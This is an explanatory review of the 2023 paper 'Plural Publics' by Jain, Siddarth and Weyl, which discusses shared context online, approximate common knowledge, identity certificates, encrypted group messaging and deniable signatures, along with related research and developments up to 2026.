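# "Plural Publics" (2023): Jain, Siddarth and Weyl on protecting shared context online

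## The paper and the problem it addresses

*Plural Publics* (2023), by Shrey Jain, Divya Siddarth and E. Glen Weyl, is a working paper of about eight pages on context in online communication. Context here means the shared background that lets people understand one another's messages. The authors argue that the internet has made this background harder to establish and protect, and they expect generative AI to make both problems worse. They think most privacy technology and policy offers only a choice between keeping a fact private and making it public. They want technology to support many bounded groups, which they call "plural publics", each with a channel in which members know what background they share.

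### Authors and origin

"Plural Publics" is dated March 2023 and carries the imprint of the Justice, Health and Democracy Impact Initiative, a collaboration between the think tank New America, Brown University's School of Public Health and Harvard's Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics. Jain was then at Microsoft Research and the University of Toronto. Siddarth was at the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on the democratic governance of new technology. Weyl, an economist, was at Microsoft Research and the Plurality Institute. Jain and Weyl both worked in Microsoft's Plural Technology Collaboratory, which Microsoft Research describes as a cross-company collaboration based in the Special Projects group.

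"Plurality" is a research and political programme for technology that helps diverse groups cooperate. Weyl and the Taiwanese technologist Audrey Tang are its best-known advocates. Its base at Harvard is GETTING-Plurality (Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance), a research network led by the political theorist Danielle Allen. The Safra Center for Ethics, in *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, listed Weyl among the members, and Microsoft Research, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Plurality Institute among the partners, so all three authors had ties to it. A Microsoft post by Jain, Easterbrook and Weyl (2023), also called *Plural Publics*, presented the paper on 19 March as joint work with the network. According to MINT Research's *GETTING-Plurality Research Network*,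 the network is now in Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation. The lab is part of the Ash Center, which hosts the paper as a policy brief.

Jain had presented a forerunner of the paper in October 2022 at Devcon, a conference in Bogotá for developers of the Ethereum blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. In *Working Towards a Plural Public via Common Knowledge and Designated Verifier Proofs*, Jain (2022) argued that people think of blockchains as financial tools and miss how well they suit cooperation. The paper again uses both ideas in the talk's title, common knowledge to establish what a group shares and designated verifier proofs to make a leaked message unconvincing to outsiders. Jain did not mention generative AI in the talk's abstract. The core of the design therefore seems to predate the worry about AI, and the case for it does not rest on AI alone.

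### Two ways to lose context

Jain and colleagues use "context" to mean background information that is approximately common knowledge among the people communicating, so that everyone has it, everyone knows that the others have it, and so on. Language is their simplest example. Family histories, professional training, national memories and secrets also serve as context, and let people convey more meaning in fewer words. Knowing what others know matters too. If two employees have each heard privately that their manager is leaving, neither can safely joke about it until each learns that the other has heard.

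Jain, Siddarth and Weyl argue that the internet damages context in two ways. People now talk to a wider range of others with whom they have less in common, so they cannot tell how much background to assume. Statements also spread quickly beyond their original setting, where new readers judge them against a different background. They add that people who fear this will stop relying on context or stop speaking clearly, so faster communication could leave people less able to communicate.

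Jain, Siddarth and Weyl use the term "context collapse" for statements travelling beyond their original setting, citing danah boyd, a scholar of social media who had written about "collapsed contexts" since 2002. boyd's own research used the term slightly differently. In *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2011) applied it to Twitter's flattening of several audiences into one. Someone whose employer, cousins and friends all follow the same account faces this difficulty when posting, before anybody forwards anything. The Twitter users Marwick and boyd spoke to coped in ways such as addressing several audiences at once or concealing subjects. Private accounts do not remove the difficulty, because the approved followers are still a mixture. A tool that only stops messages from leaking would not remove it either.

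Sarmiento and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of the withdrawal that Jain and colleagues fear. A large proportion of participants in their social media study no longer posted publicly, or at all, and their profiles on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter were empty. The researchers blame two decades of increasingly public broadcasting and the context collapse that came with it. But that explanation is a historical argument, and other changes, such as feeds full of professional video, could also explain the empty profiles.

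### Contextual integrity

Jain and colleagues contrast context collapse with "contextual integrity", a term from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she proposed that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a physician who may share a patient's symptoms and family history with other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

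Jain and colleagues describe contextual integrity more strictly than Nissenbaum does. They say speakers should understand the contexts in which others will interpret their statements, and information should "not leave these contexts". Nissenbaum's theory has no such rule. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), she judges a flow of information by the type of information, the people involved and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information moves. In her example of a mortgage application, a credit bureau sends the applicant's report to a bank on condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. "In confidence" is only one transmission principle, and others include sale, reciprocity and legal requirement.

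A tool that keeps every message inside its channel enforces only confidentiality. It would stop Zimmer's physician from consulting a specialist outside the channel. It would not stop an insurer who is a member of a hospital chat from seeing information the insurer should not have, because that information never leaves the channel.

Nissenbaum also uses "context" more broadly. She argues that contexts are social spheres such as healthcare, education and politics, each with its own roles, purposes and norms, rather than individual technical platforms. For Jain and colleagues, context is whatever a particular set of speakers knows in common, and a channel contains it. Others have narrowed the theory too. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, and judged that eight had replaced appropriate flow with something else,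 such as preventing leaks, minimising data or complying with the law.

None of this defeats the proposal, since groups often want confidentiality. But Nissenbaum's theory supports the tools only where a group's norms call for it. Jain and colleagues leave open how overlapping publics could exchange information without damaging contextual integrity, which would be the first question under her theory.

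### What generative models add

Jain and colleagues expect generative models to produce persuasive content more cheaply than people can, and to carry information easily between tasks and domains. In the Microsoft post, Jain, Easterbrook and Weyl explain that this affects context because people may soon get most of their information from global models instead of from organisations with known audiences. They add that developers train models on what people share, and the models recombine it in ways that researchers are only beginning to understand.

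"Plural Publics" uses voice cloning as its main example. Scammers take voice clips that someone has posted online, use a model to imitate the speaker, and deceive relatives who think they are hearing a person they love. Jain and colleagues, who cite a Washington Post report of 5 March 2023, treat this as an extreme case of context collapse. The clip has left its original setting, but the relative is deceived by a forged statement, not by a genuine one taken out of context, and wrongly assumes that the caller shares the family's history. A question that only the real person could answer would expose the fraud, which is what the paper's epigraph means by "Our secrets will be our Turing Tests" (a Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a human). The example makes a good case for checking who is in a conversation. It is weaker support for sealing conversations, because the scammer can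 work from clips that the speaker posted openly.

More recent work supports the claim that models move information between contexts. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, observe that developers once built each system for a specific application, which fixed its context, whereas people now ask the same language model about grammar, medical questions and legal worries. Privacy protections have not kept up with this change. Of 31 papers on the privacy of users' prompts, more than three-quarters proposed a framework for all uses, and all 11 publicly available tools that they examined were for general chatbot use. These counts describe the design of privacy tools and do not measure how often people are harmed.

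*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) deals with AI systems that remember earlier sessions. A user may properly mention an illness while asking for health advice, but harm occurs when the system carries that information into a setting with different norms. Jain and colleagues did not describe this kind of context collapse, since they were writing mainly about messages between people. A secure channel between two friends does not prevent an assistant from misusing what one of them has told it.

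### Publics in place of privacy

Jain and colleagues define a public as a digital communication channel whose members have a "confident understanding of the context surrounding their messages". Members must also be confident that the others are confident, and so on. Publics can overlap or nest. For example, a hospital's staff, its nurses, and a union that some of those nurses belong to could each have their own public.

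The abstract of *Plural Publics* on the Ash Center's site has a different emphasis. It describes publics as associations, "each externally private" but able to coordinate and share internally. That wording excludes a channel that anyone can read, whereas the paper's definition might include one if its members were sure of their context. The paper's proposals serve both external privacy and shared context, though a group could easily want one without the other.

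Jain and colleagues take the word "public", and the idea of publics that emerge to coordinate action on shared concerns, from *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) by the American philosopher John Dewey. They take the idea that shared secrets give such action a foundation from the sociologist Georg Simmel, writing in 1906. They also credit the internet pioneer J. C. R. Licklider with anticipating, in 1968, the communication difficulties that a computer network could create.

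Dewey's publics, however, are groups of people affected by a shared problem, not channels. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes his starting point that people's acts have consequences for others, and that those who perceive the consequences try to control them. Everyone affected by a problem belongs to a potential public, which becomes an actual one when its members recognise the problem and act together. Farrell and Han build on this to describe a public as a lasting, changing relationship among people, in which members' beliefs and the group's understandings keep shaping each other.

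One case in "Plural Publics" is the public that formed around an algorithm for allocating kidneys to transplant patients in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, then had to share it with patients and donor families who understood the problem differently. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. At the start these people had a common problem but little common context, so they would have counted as a public for Dewey but not for Jain and colleagues. A group chat among old friends is the reverse case, since they have common context but no joint purpose.

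Farrell and Han also describe ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota. Its members disagreed sharply in 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally. They stayed together, which Farrell and Han credit to years of practice in negotiating their interests, including a four-hour meeting of organisers every other Monday. In this account people build shared context slowly, partly by arguing, whereas *Plural Publics* mostly treats it as something a group already has, which technology can help members recognise and guard. The two accounts are compatible, since Farrell and Han accept that publics typically depend on technology for their internal exchanges. But a group with excellent communication channels may still have no reason to act together.

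### The political case

The paper closes with an argument about democracy. At the 2021 Summit for Democracy, Eric Lander, then the US president's science adviser, named privacy-enhancing technologies as a main category of "Technology for Democracy". Jain and colleagues find this imprecise. They write that authoritarian regimes are usually comfortable with individual privacy and may even promote it, but fear people coordinating outside the state's view and control. They conclude that technology for pluralist societies should aim above all to support groups.

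For support, "Plural Publics" quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of nineteenth-century America, who wrote that a despot easily forgives subjects for not loving him, "provided they do not love each other". The quotation fairly represents his argument in *Democracy In America, Volume 2* that despotism is most secure when it keeps people apart, and that equality makes this easier by placing them side by side without a common tie.

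Tocqueville's remedies, though, are open. He recommends local self-government because neighbours who must run their own affairs learn to depend on one another. He admires American associations, including one in which 100,000 men publicly swore off spirits. He thinks associations also need newspapers, because people who want to combine are often scattered and cannot find each other. His argument gives good support for helping groups to form but less for shielding them from outsiders, although he was describing a country where citizens could associate freely, and dissidents under a despot would need more protection.

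The appeal to Hannah Arendt is weaker. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she does say that tyrannies isolate people politically while leaving private life intact, and that power comes from people acting together. But she distinguishes tyranny from the book's subject, totalitarian rule, which "destroys private life as well". Her argument supports a more modest conclusion than the paper draws. It shows that individual privacy is not enough to keep people free, because a ruler can leave private life alone and still prevent people from acting together. That is no reason to rank individual privacy below the protection of groups, and under a regime that attacks private life people would need both.

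Protected groups can also work against democracy. Farrell and Han point out that civil society organisations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Jain and colleagues concede that criminal organisations also need to form and protect secret context. They do not claim that any tool they propose is necessary or sufficient for plural publics.

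## Establishing a shared context: common knowledge, group chats, ledgers and certificates

Members of a public, as Jain and colleagues define it, must be confident that the others share their context and are equally confident that it is shared. Group chats, distributed ledgers and identity certificates, three of the paper's five tools, mainly help establish that confidence. The other two, encryption and deniable messages, mainly protect what people then say.

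### Common knowledge and its approximate form

If two employees have each heard privately that their manager is leaving, they both know it, but it is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Messages that might go astray can never create common knowledge. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, the working-paper version of the 1997 article that Jain and colleagues cite, explain why with a story about two generals. The generals will win only if the enemy is unprepared and both attack. The first general learns that the enemy is unprepared and sends a messenger, who may not get through. The second general sends back a confirmation, which may also go missing, so the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. However many messages get through, the general who sent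 the last one cannot be sure it arrived. Generals who refuse any risk of attacking alone will therefore never attack.

Most groups can accept a small risk. Morris and Shin replace knowledge with probabilistic belief. A fact is "common p-belief" when every member of the group believes it with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that all the others do too, and so on. The required p depends on the stakes. If each general gains 1 from a successful attack and loses M from a failed one, attacking is worthwhile only if the other general will join with probability at least M/(M+1).

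Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten tenants are considering a rent strike. Each gains 1 if all ten join, loses 3 by joining when anyone else stays out, and gets 0 by staying out. A tenant who believes with probability p that the other nine will join expects a payoff of p − 3(1 − p) from joining, which is positive only when p is above 75%. An organiser posts the plan in a group chat, and each tenant reads it with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. For a tenant who has read it, the chance that all nine others have too is only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so that tenant should stay out. If each tenant reads the message with probability 0.99, that chance rises to about 91% and the strike can go ahead. The break-even probability of each tenant reading the message is about 0.97.

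Even at 91%, the strike is possible but not guaranteed. A tenant who expects the other readers to join should join, but if they all expect each other to stay out, staying out is equally reasonable. Morris and Shin find the same two outcomes for their generals.

The calculation also assumes that the tenants read independently. If they all hear the plan at one meeting, each can see the others there and be almost certain that they heard it too, even if one meeting in ten is cancelled. The threshold also falls when losses are shared. In a version of the generals' story where a lone attack hurts both generals equally, it falls to M/(2M+1), or 43% when M is 3. A family whose members share losses could therefore act on weaker evidence than a group of strangers.

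Sending more confirmations can make coordination less likely. Morris and Shin show that self-interested generals who keep confirming each other's messages never attack, even when messengers almost always get through. If the second general hears nothing, the most likely explanation is that the enemy is prepared, so he stays put. If the first general sends a message and gets no reply, his message is slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply, so he stays put too. The same reasoning applies at every later step. A single message with no reply expected works much better, because the sender can rely on the messenger usually getting through.

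Approximate common knowledge is not enough for every purpose. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two people want to meet on a street, near the open-air bar at one end if it is dry and near the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One can see the weather, and the other has a forecast that is nearly always right. They can stand anywhere along the street, so each shifts a little towards the spot the other would choose if the forecast were wrong, then adjusts to the other's shift. The only stable plan is to go to the same spot whatever the weather. Morris and Shin call this case extreme, but suggest it may help explain why conventions such as the meanings of sentences stay simple. "Plural Publics" gives language as its simplest example of context, so the paper's standard may be enough for a yes-or-no decision but too weak for finer shades of meaning.

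Jain and colleagues do not say how high the probability must be in a public. One of their open questions is whether anyone can measure the context a person needs to enter a public. They would also have to choose a definition of approximate common knowledge, since *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) shows that replacing "knowledge" with "belief with probability p" in different standard definitions of common knowledge produces very different notions.

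### Group chats

A group chat gives its members a single setting and, usually, a visible list of who is in it, while a post to a mixed audience of followers offers neither. But Jain and colleagues point out that members find it hard to tell how many others are paying attention, and therefore whether a message has become shared context or gone unheard. The chapter *Association and ⿻ Publics* in *Plurality*, a later book from the same research programme, compares posting online to handing out a pamphlet. A pamphlet may persuade each reader, but its readers cannot see one another as people at a protest can.

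The tenants could ask everyone to reply in the chat by six o'clock. Ten replies would show that everyone had read the plan, but each tenant still wouldn't know whether the other nine had come back to check the count. If each did so with probability 0.9, the chance that all nine had done so would again be 39%. This would work only if checking were close to automatic, which is more likely in a small group whose members talk every day than in a chat that most of them have muted.

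### Distributed ledgers

Blockchains are the best-known distributed ledgers. The computers that keep one add an entry only when they agree on it. Jain and colleagues say ledgers can bring context close to common knowledge among the participating machines. They cite *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (2017), in which Halpern and Pass worked out exactly what the machines can know.

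Each machine has its own copy of the ledger, and the copies may differ in their latest entries. A machine therefore treats an entry as settled only after enough others have followed it. Halpern and Pass show that the ledger needs two properties. The first is consistency, which means that once an entry is settled for one honest machine, it stays in every honest machine's copy. A machine is honest if it has followed the rules since it joined. The second is growth, which means that within a fixed delay every honest copy becomes at least as long as any other honest copy was. Without growth, another machine's copy might stay too short for the entry to count as settled there. With both properties, all honest machines will know of the entry within the delay, will know that the others will know of it within a further delay, and so on. This includes machines that join later.

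Bitcoin's protocol provides these properties only with high probability, and only if most participants are honest and its settings suit the network's delays. The properties let two parties sign within a short time of each other after some event appears on the ledger, but some contracts need more. If the signatures themselves must go on the ledger, it also has to accept new entries promptly. If the contract measures its deadline in ledger entries, other traffic must leave room for the signatures before the deadline.

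A ledger would do little for the tenants. It might almost guarantee that each tenant's computer holds the plan, but if each tenant still reads it with probability 0.9, confidence stays at 39%. Jain and colleagues recognise this gap between what a computer stores and what its owner has read, and say that it needs much more study. Plurality explains why the gap is wide on existing blockchains. People are paid to maintain the record, so most participants let software check entries and do not watch the record themselves. Participants are also likely to be whoever can profit, rather than people with a common cause.

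The problem is easier for machines than for people. Morris and Shin note that processors generally follow the rules their designers give them, so it is enough that messages usually arrive. People, however, may hold back to avoid being the only one who acts.

The text on a ledger is fixed, so tenants who read the plan there can be confident that other readers saw the same words. Many chat services, by contrast, let senders edit or delete a message after some members have read it. But most existing ledgers are a poor fit for a private group because they are open to the public. Jain and colleagues want ledgers that are much faster and cheaper and that protect privacy much better.

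### Identity certificates

An identity certificate is a cryptographically signed statement about a person. A hospital could issue one stating that someone is a nurse there. The nurse keeps a private key, a secret number used to prove that the certificate is theirs. Anyone who trusts the hospital can check its signature. According to Jain and colleagues, the most widely used system is X.509, which websites use to identify themselves to browsers. They also list newer systems, such as BBS+ and U-Prove, that let people prove one fact without showing a whole document.

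Certificates could assure the tenants that nobody in the chat is a stranger posing as a neighbour, but they would not show who was reading. They are also only indirect evidence of shared context, since a nurse who started yesterday can hold the same certificate as one who has worked on the ward for twenty years.

Jain and colleagues accept that people can forge certificates or steal keys, and suggest relying on several certificates at once. How much this helps depends on whether the certificates fail independently. If they do, and an impostor can get past each of three certificates 5% of the time, all three fail together 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000 attempts. But if in one attempt in a hundred the impostor has stolen the phone that holds all three keys, the combined failure rate is at least 1%, or 80 times the independent rate. Three certificates that all rely on the same passport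 check have a similar weakness.

A thief with the key can present a valid certificate. Hijacked accounts pose a similar problem. Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*, describes a spam attack in October on TechHub, a server in the "fediverse", a network of independently run social media servers. The spam came from many hijacked accounts, which the administrators could not simply ban because they belonged to legitimate users.

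Jain and colleagues hope newer methods will reduce the danger. With social recovery, an owner chooses people in advance who can together move the account to a new key if the old one is lost or stolen. Account abstraction puts the account under programmable rules, such as a spending limit or a second approval, instead of the control of a single key. Non-transferability stops a holder from selling or passing on a certificate. Social recovery still depends on the chosen people recognising a genuine request, and a scammer with a cloned voice could try to deceive them.

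### Identity wallets in 2026

The European Union is building a system of this kind for the general public. Its digital identity wallet is an optional phone app for storing official documents, such as an identity card, a driving licence or education records. GDPR Local's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* explains that "selective disclosure" lets users share only what a service needs. They could prove they are over 18, for example, without giving their name or address.

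Every EU member state was supposed to introduce a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), published on 2 December, the Latvian official Gatis Ozols says that practically no country will meet the deadline. Certification may explain why his count is lower than Euronews'. The European Commission is still developing the requirements, and Interoperable Europe records that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put a draft certification scheme out for consultation only in April. Digital rights groups have also warned that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

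Even a finished wallet would meet only part of the need that Jain and colleagues describe. Official documents can show that someone is a graduate or a licensed driver, but a tenants' group would have to certify its own members. The theft of one phone also exposes all the documents in its wallet, so they do not provide the independent checks that make a combination of certificates strong.

### Group spaces in 2026

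In 2023 Jain and colleagues named eight protocols that were experimenting with combinations of the tools they discussed: Spritely, Mastodon, Nostr, AT Protocol, Farcaster, Lens, Status and DSNP. They did not say that any had succeeded.

AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky, has since come close to the paper's idea of a bounded public. As recently as August 2026, all data stored on it was public by design, including every post, follow and block. On 1 December, its developers released a public beta of "spaces", which let people share data with a chosen group. AT Protocol's *The Spaces Public Beta is Now Live* says that a space defines "a social context and a boundary around that context". Within 24 hours, more than 1,300 of the servers that hold users' data had enabled the feature.

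In each space, an account called the space authority decides which other accounts may enter. Members' contributions stay on their own servers, and approved apps collect them from there. A related specification, Atmosphere Groups, lets the same group appear in several apps, and the photo-sharing app Grain already uses it. But AT Protocol's *The Atproto Spaces Alpha is Live* (2026) warned in August that spaces provide "access control not confidentiality", because the data is not encrypted and any user or app with access can read it. Access rules also determine only who may read a message, so the tenants would still not know who had read it.

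Bluesky's own app has been slower to adopt groups. It added group chats for up to 50 people in June, and Dina (2026), in *Bluesky launches group chats and pivots to communities as growth stalls*, reported that larger communities would follow. But in November, bnewbold.net (2026) wrote on the developers' forum, in *Atproto spaces alpha updates*, that the app team was not planning to release a group or community feature in December.

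Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has private messages and followers-only posts. It released version 5.0 on 2 December, with new labels that, according to Mastodon (2026), state who can see a followers-only post. The labels help authors know their audience, but they help the audience less, because an author's followers may have nothing in common except the author and have little reason to be confident of one another.

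Spritely's aims are closer to those of Jain and colleagues. Plurality describes it as a project to create self-governing private communities where users can tell their contexts apart and move between them. Its leader, Christine Lemmer-Webber, co-wrote ActivityPub, the standard that Mastodon uses. The book describes DSNP as a blockchain-based foundation for social networking, backed by the philanthropist Frank McCourt.

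## Protecting a shared context: encryption, disappearing messages and deniable signatures

Once a group knows who its members are and what they share, it may want to keep its conversations from being read or reused elsewhere. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages. Disappearing messages and deniable signatures limit what members can do with them later.

### End-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles each message so that only the recipients' devices can unscramble it. The company that carries the message cannot read it, nor can someone who breaks into the company's servers. WhatsApp and Signal both work this way.

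Jain and colleagues write that this "prevents information from being shared across publics", which is too strong, because anyone who can read a message can forward it, photograph it or describe it to a friend. They themselves complain that group chats make this easy. Plurality distinguishes more carefully between snooping by outsiders and over-sharing by members. Most cryptography addresses only snooping, although insiders such as Edward Snowden, who leaked files from the US National Security Agency, are a major threat to secrets.

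### Agreeing who belongs

Jain and colleagues say that the members of an encrypted public must also agree on who belongs to it and be able to authenticate themselves to each other. They expect generative models to make this harder, presumably because an impostor in an online meeting can now imitate a member's face and voice.

Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in July 2023, ties a group's encryption keys to its membership list. Whenever someone joins or leaves, the group moves to a new "epoch" with new keys, which each device computes partly from the list and the history of changes to it. Two devices with different lists get different keys and cannot read each other's messages, so a server cannot quietly show Alice one list and Bob another. MLS relies on a separate service, which the app's operator has to provide, to link each key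 to a real person.

Even a list that every device agrees on can include the wrong person. In March 2025, senior US officials used a Signal group to discuss air strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser, had added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, apparently by mistake. Goldberg reported that he appeared as "JG" and that nobody seemed to notice him. The leak did not require breaking Signal's encryption. MLS would not have prevented it, because the officials' phones correctly listed a member who should not have been there. A group that admitted only holders of a government certificate might have kept him out.

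### Disappearing messages

Disappearing messages delete themselves from participants' devices after a set time. Jain and colleagues value them because they stop participants from proving later what someone said, but this works only if nobody saves a copy first. For example, Waltz set some messages to disappear after one week and others after four, but Goldberg kept copies.

Leiken and Park (2026), in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, argue that disappearing messages still matter because they change the default. An ordinary chat leaves a record unless someone deletes it. A disappearing chat leaves one only if someone deliberately saves it at the time, like secretly recording a conversation on a walk in the woods. A friend who turns hostile a year later will therefore usually have no record of the chat.

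But deletion can look suspicious. *Real-World Deniability in Messaging* (Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, 2025) describes a Swiss criminal case in which the judges treated the disappearance of WhatsApp exchanges from the appellant's phone as a further sign of guilt. In a US case that Leiken and Park cite, a court penalised a company for deleting files after litigation had begun. Nobody could recover the files, but leftover data proved that they had been deleted.

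### Signatures that convince only one person

Deniable messages are meant for cases where a copy survives. The recipient can be sure who sent the message but cannot prove it to anyone else.

With an ordinary digital signature, Alice signs a message with her private key, and anyone who has her public key can check it. If Bob passes the message to Charlie, Charlie can be as sure as Bob that Alice signed it. In 2016, Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign suggested that leaked emails were doctored. But mail servers had automatically signed the emails as a defence against spam, and security researchers used the signatures to show that nobody had altered them, as Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues recount in *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*

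Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo introduced designated verifier proofs, the basis of designated verifier signatures, in 1996. Alice sends Bob a proof that either she signed the message or she knows Bob's private key. The proof is "zero-knowledge", so it shows that the statement is true without revealing which half is true. Bob knows that he did not make the proof and trusts that nobody has stolen his key, so he concludes that Alice signed. Charlie cannot draw that conclusion, because Bob knows his own key and could have made an equally valid proof for any message.

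This works only if Bob could have forged the proof. Bertram and Lehmann, in *Deniability for Signed Credentials*, therefore require assurance that the verifier knows the private key. Bottazzi and Jain admit in their forum post, *Making Designated Verifier Signatures Compatible on Ethereum*, that a forger would have to type in the key by hand, which is unsafe and may be impossible if a hardware wallet holds it. If Charlie knows that Bob's key is in such a wallet, he has good reason to believe that Alice signed.

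Signal and WhatsApp get a similar result in two-person conversations without using this kind of signature. They build on an earlier system, Off-the-Record Messaging, in which Alice and Bob share a secret key and use it to label their messages. When Bob receives a correctly labelled message that he did not write, he knows it came from Alice, but the label does not prove this to anyone else because he could have made it himself. Billions of people thus already have deniable messages in a technical sense. MLS requires members to sign their messages and is not claimed to provide deniability. A public that wants both an agreed membership list and deniable messages would need more than standard MLS.

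### The prototype and its successors

Jain and the developer Enrico Bottazzi built a prototype that works with Ethereum account keys. It checks Alice's signature and Bob's key separately, and reveals only whether at least one check succeeded. According to Bottazzi's *designated-verifier-proof* (2022), each proof must satisfy 1,756,287 constraints, or small arithmetic conditions, and the sender needs a 1.2 GB file called a proving key. On a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors, generating a proof took 66 seconds and checking it took one second. Preparing the inputs took another 232 seconds, which probably explains why Bottazzi and Jain give a proving time of around five minutes in their forum post. Nobody has audited the code, and Bottazzi advises against using it in a real product.

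That is far too slow for a chat, but the delay comes from the method of proof, not the basic idea. Bertram and Lehmann prove the same kind of either-or statement, for the same type of signature, in about 195 bytes, using a much simpler proof tailored to that signature. They propose it for the EU's digital identity wallet. A bank could then check a customer's signed identity document, but a thief who stole the bank's copy could not use the signature to prove to a buyer that the data was genuine. Each signed document is good for only one use, because a second use would expose the same number and let outsiders link the two uses.

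### Why groups need consistency

Suppose one of the ten tenants planning a rent strike sends each of the other nine a separate designated verifier signature. A dishonest sender could give five of them real signatures and the other four fakes that fail when checked. The five would know who sent the plan but not whether the others knew, so its authorship would not be common knowledge. Cryptographers therefore require "consistency", which means that if one designated recipient can verify a message, they all can.

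The obvious ways to achieve this have drawbacks. If the statement being proved were "I signed this, or I know the key of at least one recipient", any tenant could impersonate the sender to the others. Changing the second part to "or I know all the recipients' keys" would prevent this, because a forgery would need all nine recipients to cooperate. But outsiders would then have little reason to suspect that a single leaker had made the message up. Bottazzi and Jain point to a more complicated design in which the sender also proves that the separate signatures are either all real or all simulated. Their prototype handles only one recipient.

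### Do people disbelieve unverified leaks?

All these techniques depend on how outsiders react to a leaked message that nobody can verify. Jain and colleagues are betting that outsiders will increasingly disbelieve it. In a footnote, they say that the loss of trust caused by generative models has a benefit, because deniability protects people better when outsiders distrust unverified information.

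But people may know that forgery is easy and still think it rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Charlie initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice has insulted him in a message to Bob. If she has, there is a 50% chance that Bob will show him the message. If she hasn't, there is a 1% chance that Bob will forge one and show him that. When Bob shows him an insulting message, Charlie should be about 85% sure that it is real. If easier forgery raises the 1% chance to 10%, Charlie's confidence should fall to about 36%. If forgery becomes easier but Bob is no more likely to do it, Charlie's confidence should stay at about 85%.

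Reitinger and colleagues ran two online surveys of 600 Americans each, in December 2021 and February 2022. Participants played jurors in the trial of a governor accused of taking a bribe, and the evidence was a screenshot of a chat. In the first survey, 100 participants heard the defence say only that the screenshot was fake. 66% of them thought the governor had definitely or probably taken the bribe, and only 5% thought the governor probably had not. Yet about 70% of participants across both surveys had faked a screenshot or believed they could.

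Supporting evidence made a large difference. The other five groups in the first survey heard from cryptographers that the app left no proof of authorship, or learned about a tool for forging chats, and at most 29% of each group believed the accusation. The second survey found that letting people try the forgery tool was significantly more persuasive than plainly worded expert testimony, but not significantly more persuasive than telling them the tool existed and showing them a fake.

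These results only partly support the bet. A denial can work, but the accused needs evidence that forgery was practical. Even then, the most common answer was that guilt and innocence were equally likely. Nearly everyone who said so voted to acquit, but that much doubt might ruin a politician facing voters. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because a defendant who offers no evidence in court may look especially guilty.

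Yadav, Gosain and Seamons (2023), in *Cryptographic Deniability*, asked 664 Americans to imagine an everyday dispute in which an acquaintance claims that someone else has spoken badly of them, and to rate their trust in the claim from 1 to 10. When the accuser was untrustworthy and the accused trustworthy, the average rating was 2.89 for a spoken claim and 6.19 when the accuser showed the chat in the app. Participants who thought chats easy to forge were only slightly less swayed by seeing one (the correlation was only 0.11). Yadav and colleagues suggest that people may assume they are unlikely to be the victim of a forgery, which fits the calculation about Charlie.

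This leaves a group that wants protection worse off, because a dishonest member could forge a message and expect people to believe it. Jain and colleagues do warn that their tools could backfire if people's habits do not match what the technology can do, especially among less technical users.

An obvious response is to make forgery easy for everyone. Collins and colleagues propose that Signal let users edit any message stored on their own phone. Rajendran, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Deniable Encrypted Messaging*, tested this with 35 students, using a modified version of Signal and an imaginary rent dispute between roommates. After seeing one roommate's phone, 71% of the students had a strong opinion about who was right. That share fell to 20% after they saw a contradictory record on the other phone and tried the editing feature, though the contradictory record alone could have caused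 much of the fall. Editable chats also have a drawback, since roommates who really disagreed about the rent would no longer have a record that could settle the matter.

### Deniable messages in court

Courts have given deniability even less weight. Yadav and colleagues examined 228 US court cases that mentioned WhatsApp. In 155 of them a party used chats as evidence, and no judge rejected the chats on the grounds that someone could have forged them. In one case, a sender deleted messages and called the recipients' screenshots forgeries, but analysts recovered nearly identical messages from the sender's phone.

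Collins and colleagues found the same pattern in Switzerland. Of 341 criminal decisions in French or Italian that mentioned WhatsApp, 140 used chats as evidence. Only two of these involved a dispute over who had written the messages, and the judges accepted the messages in both. No decision considered deniability. In one of the two disputes, a woman said that someone might have altered the messages or the sender's name. The judges found this unconvincing and declined to order an examination of the phones, partly because the result would not have changed their ruling.

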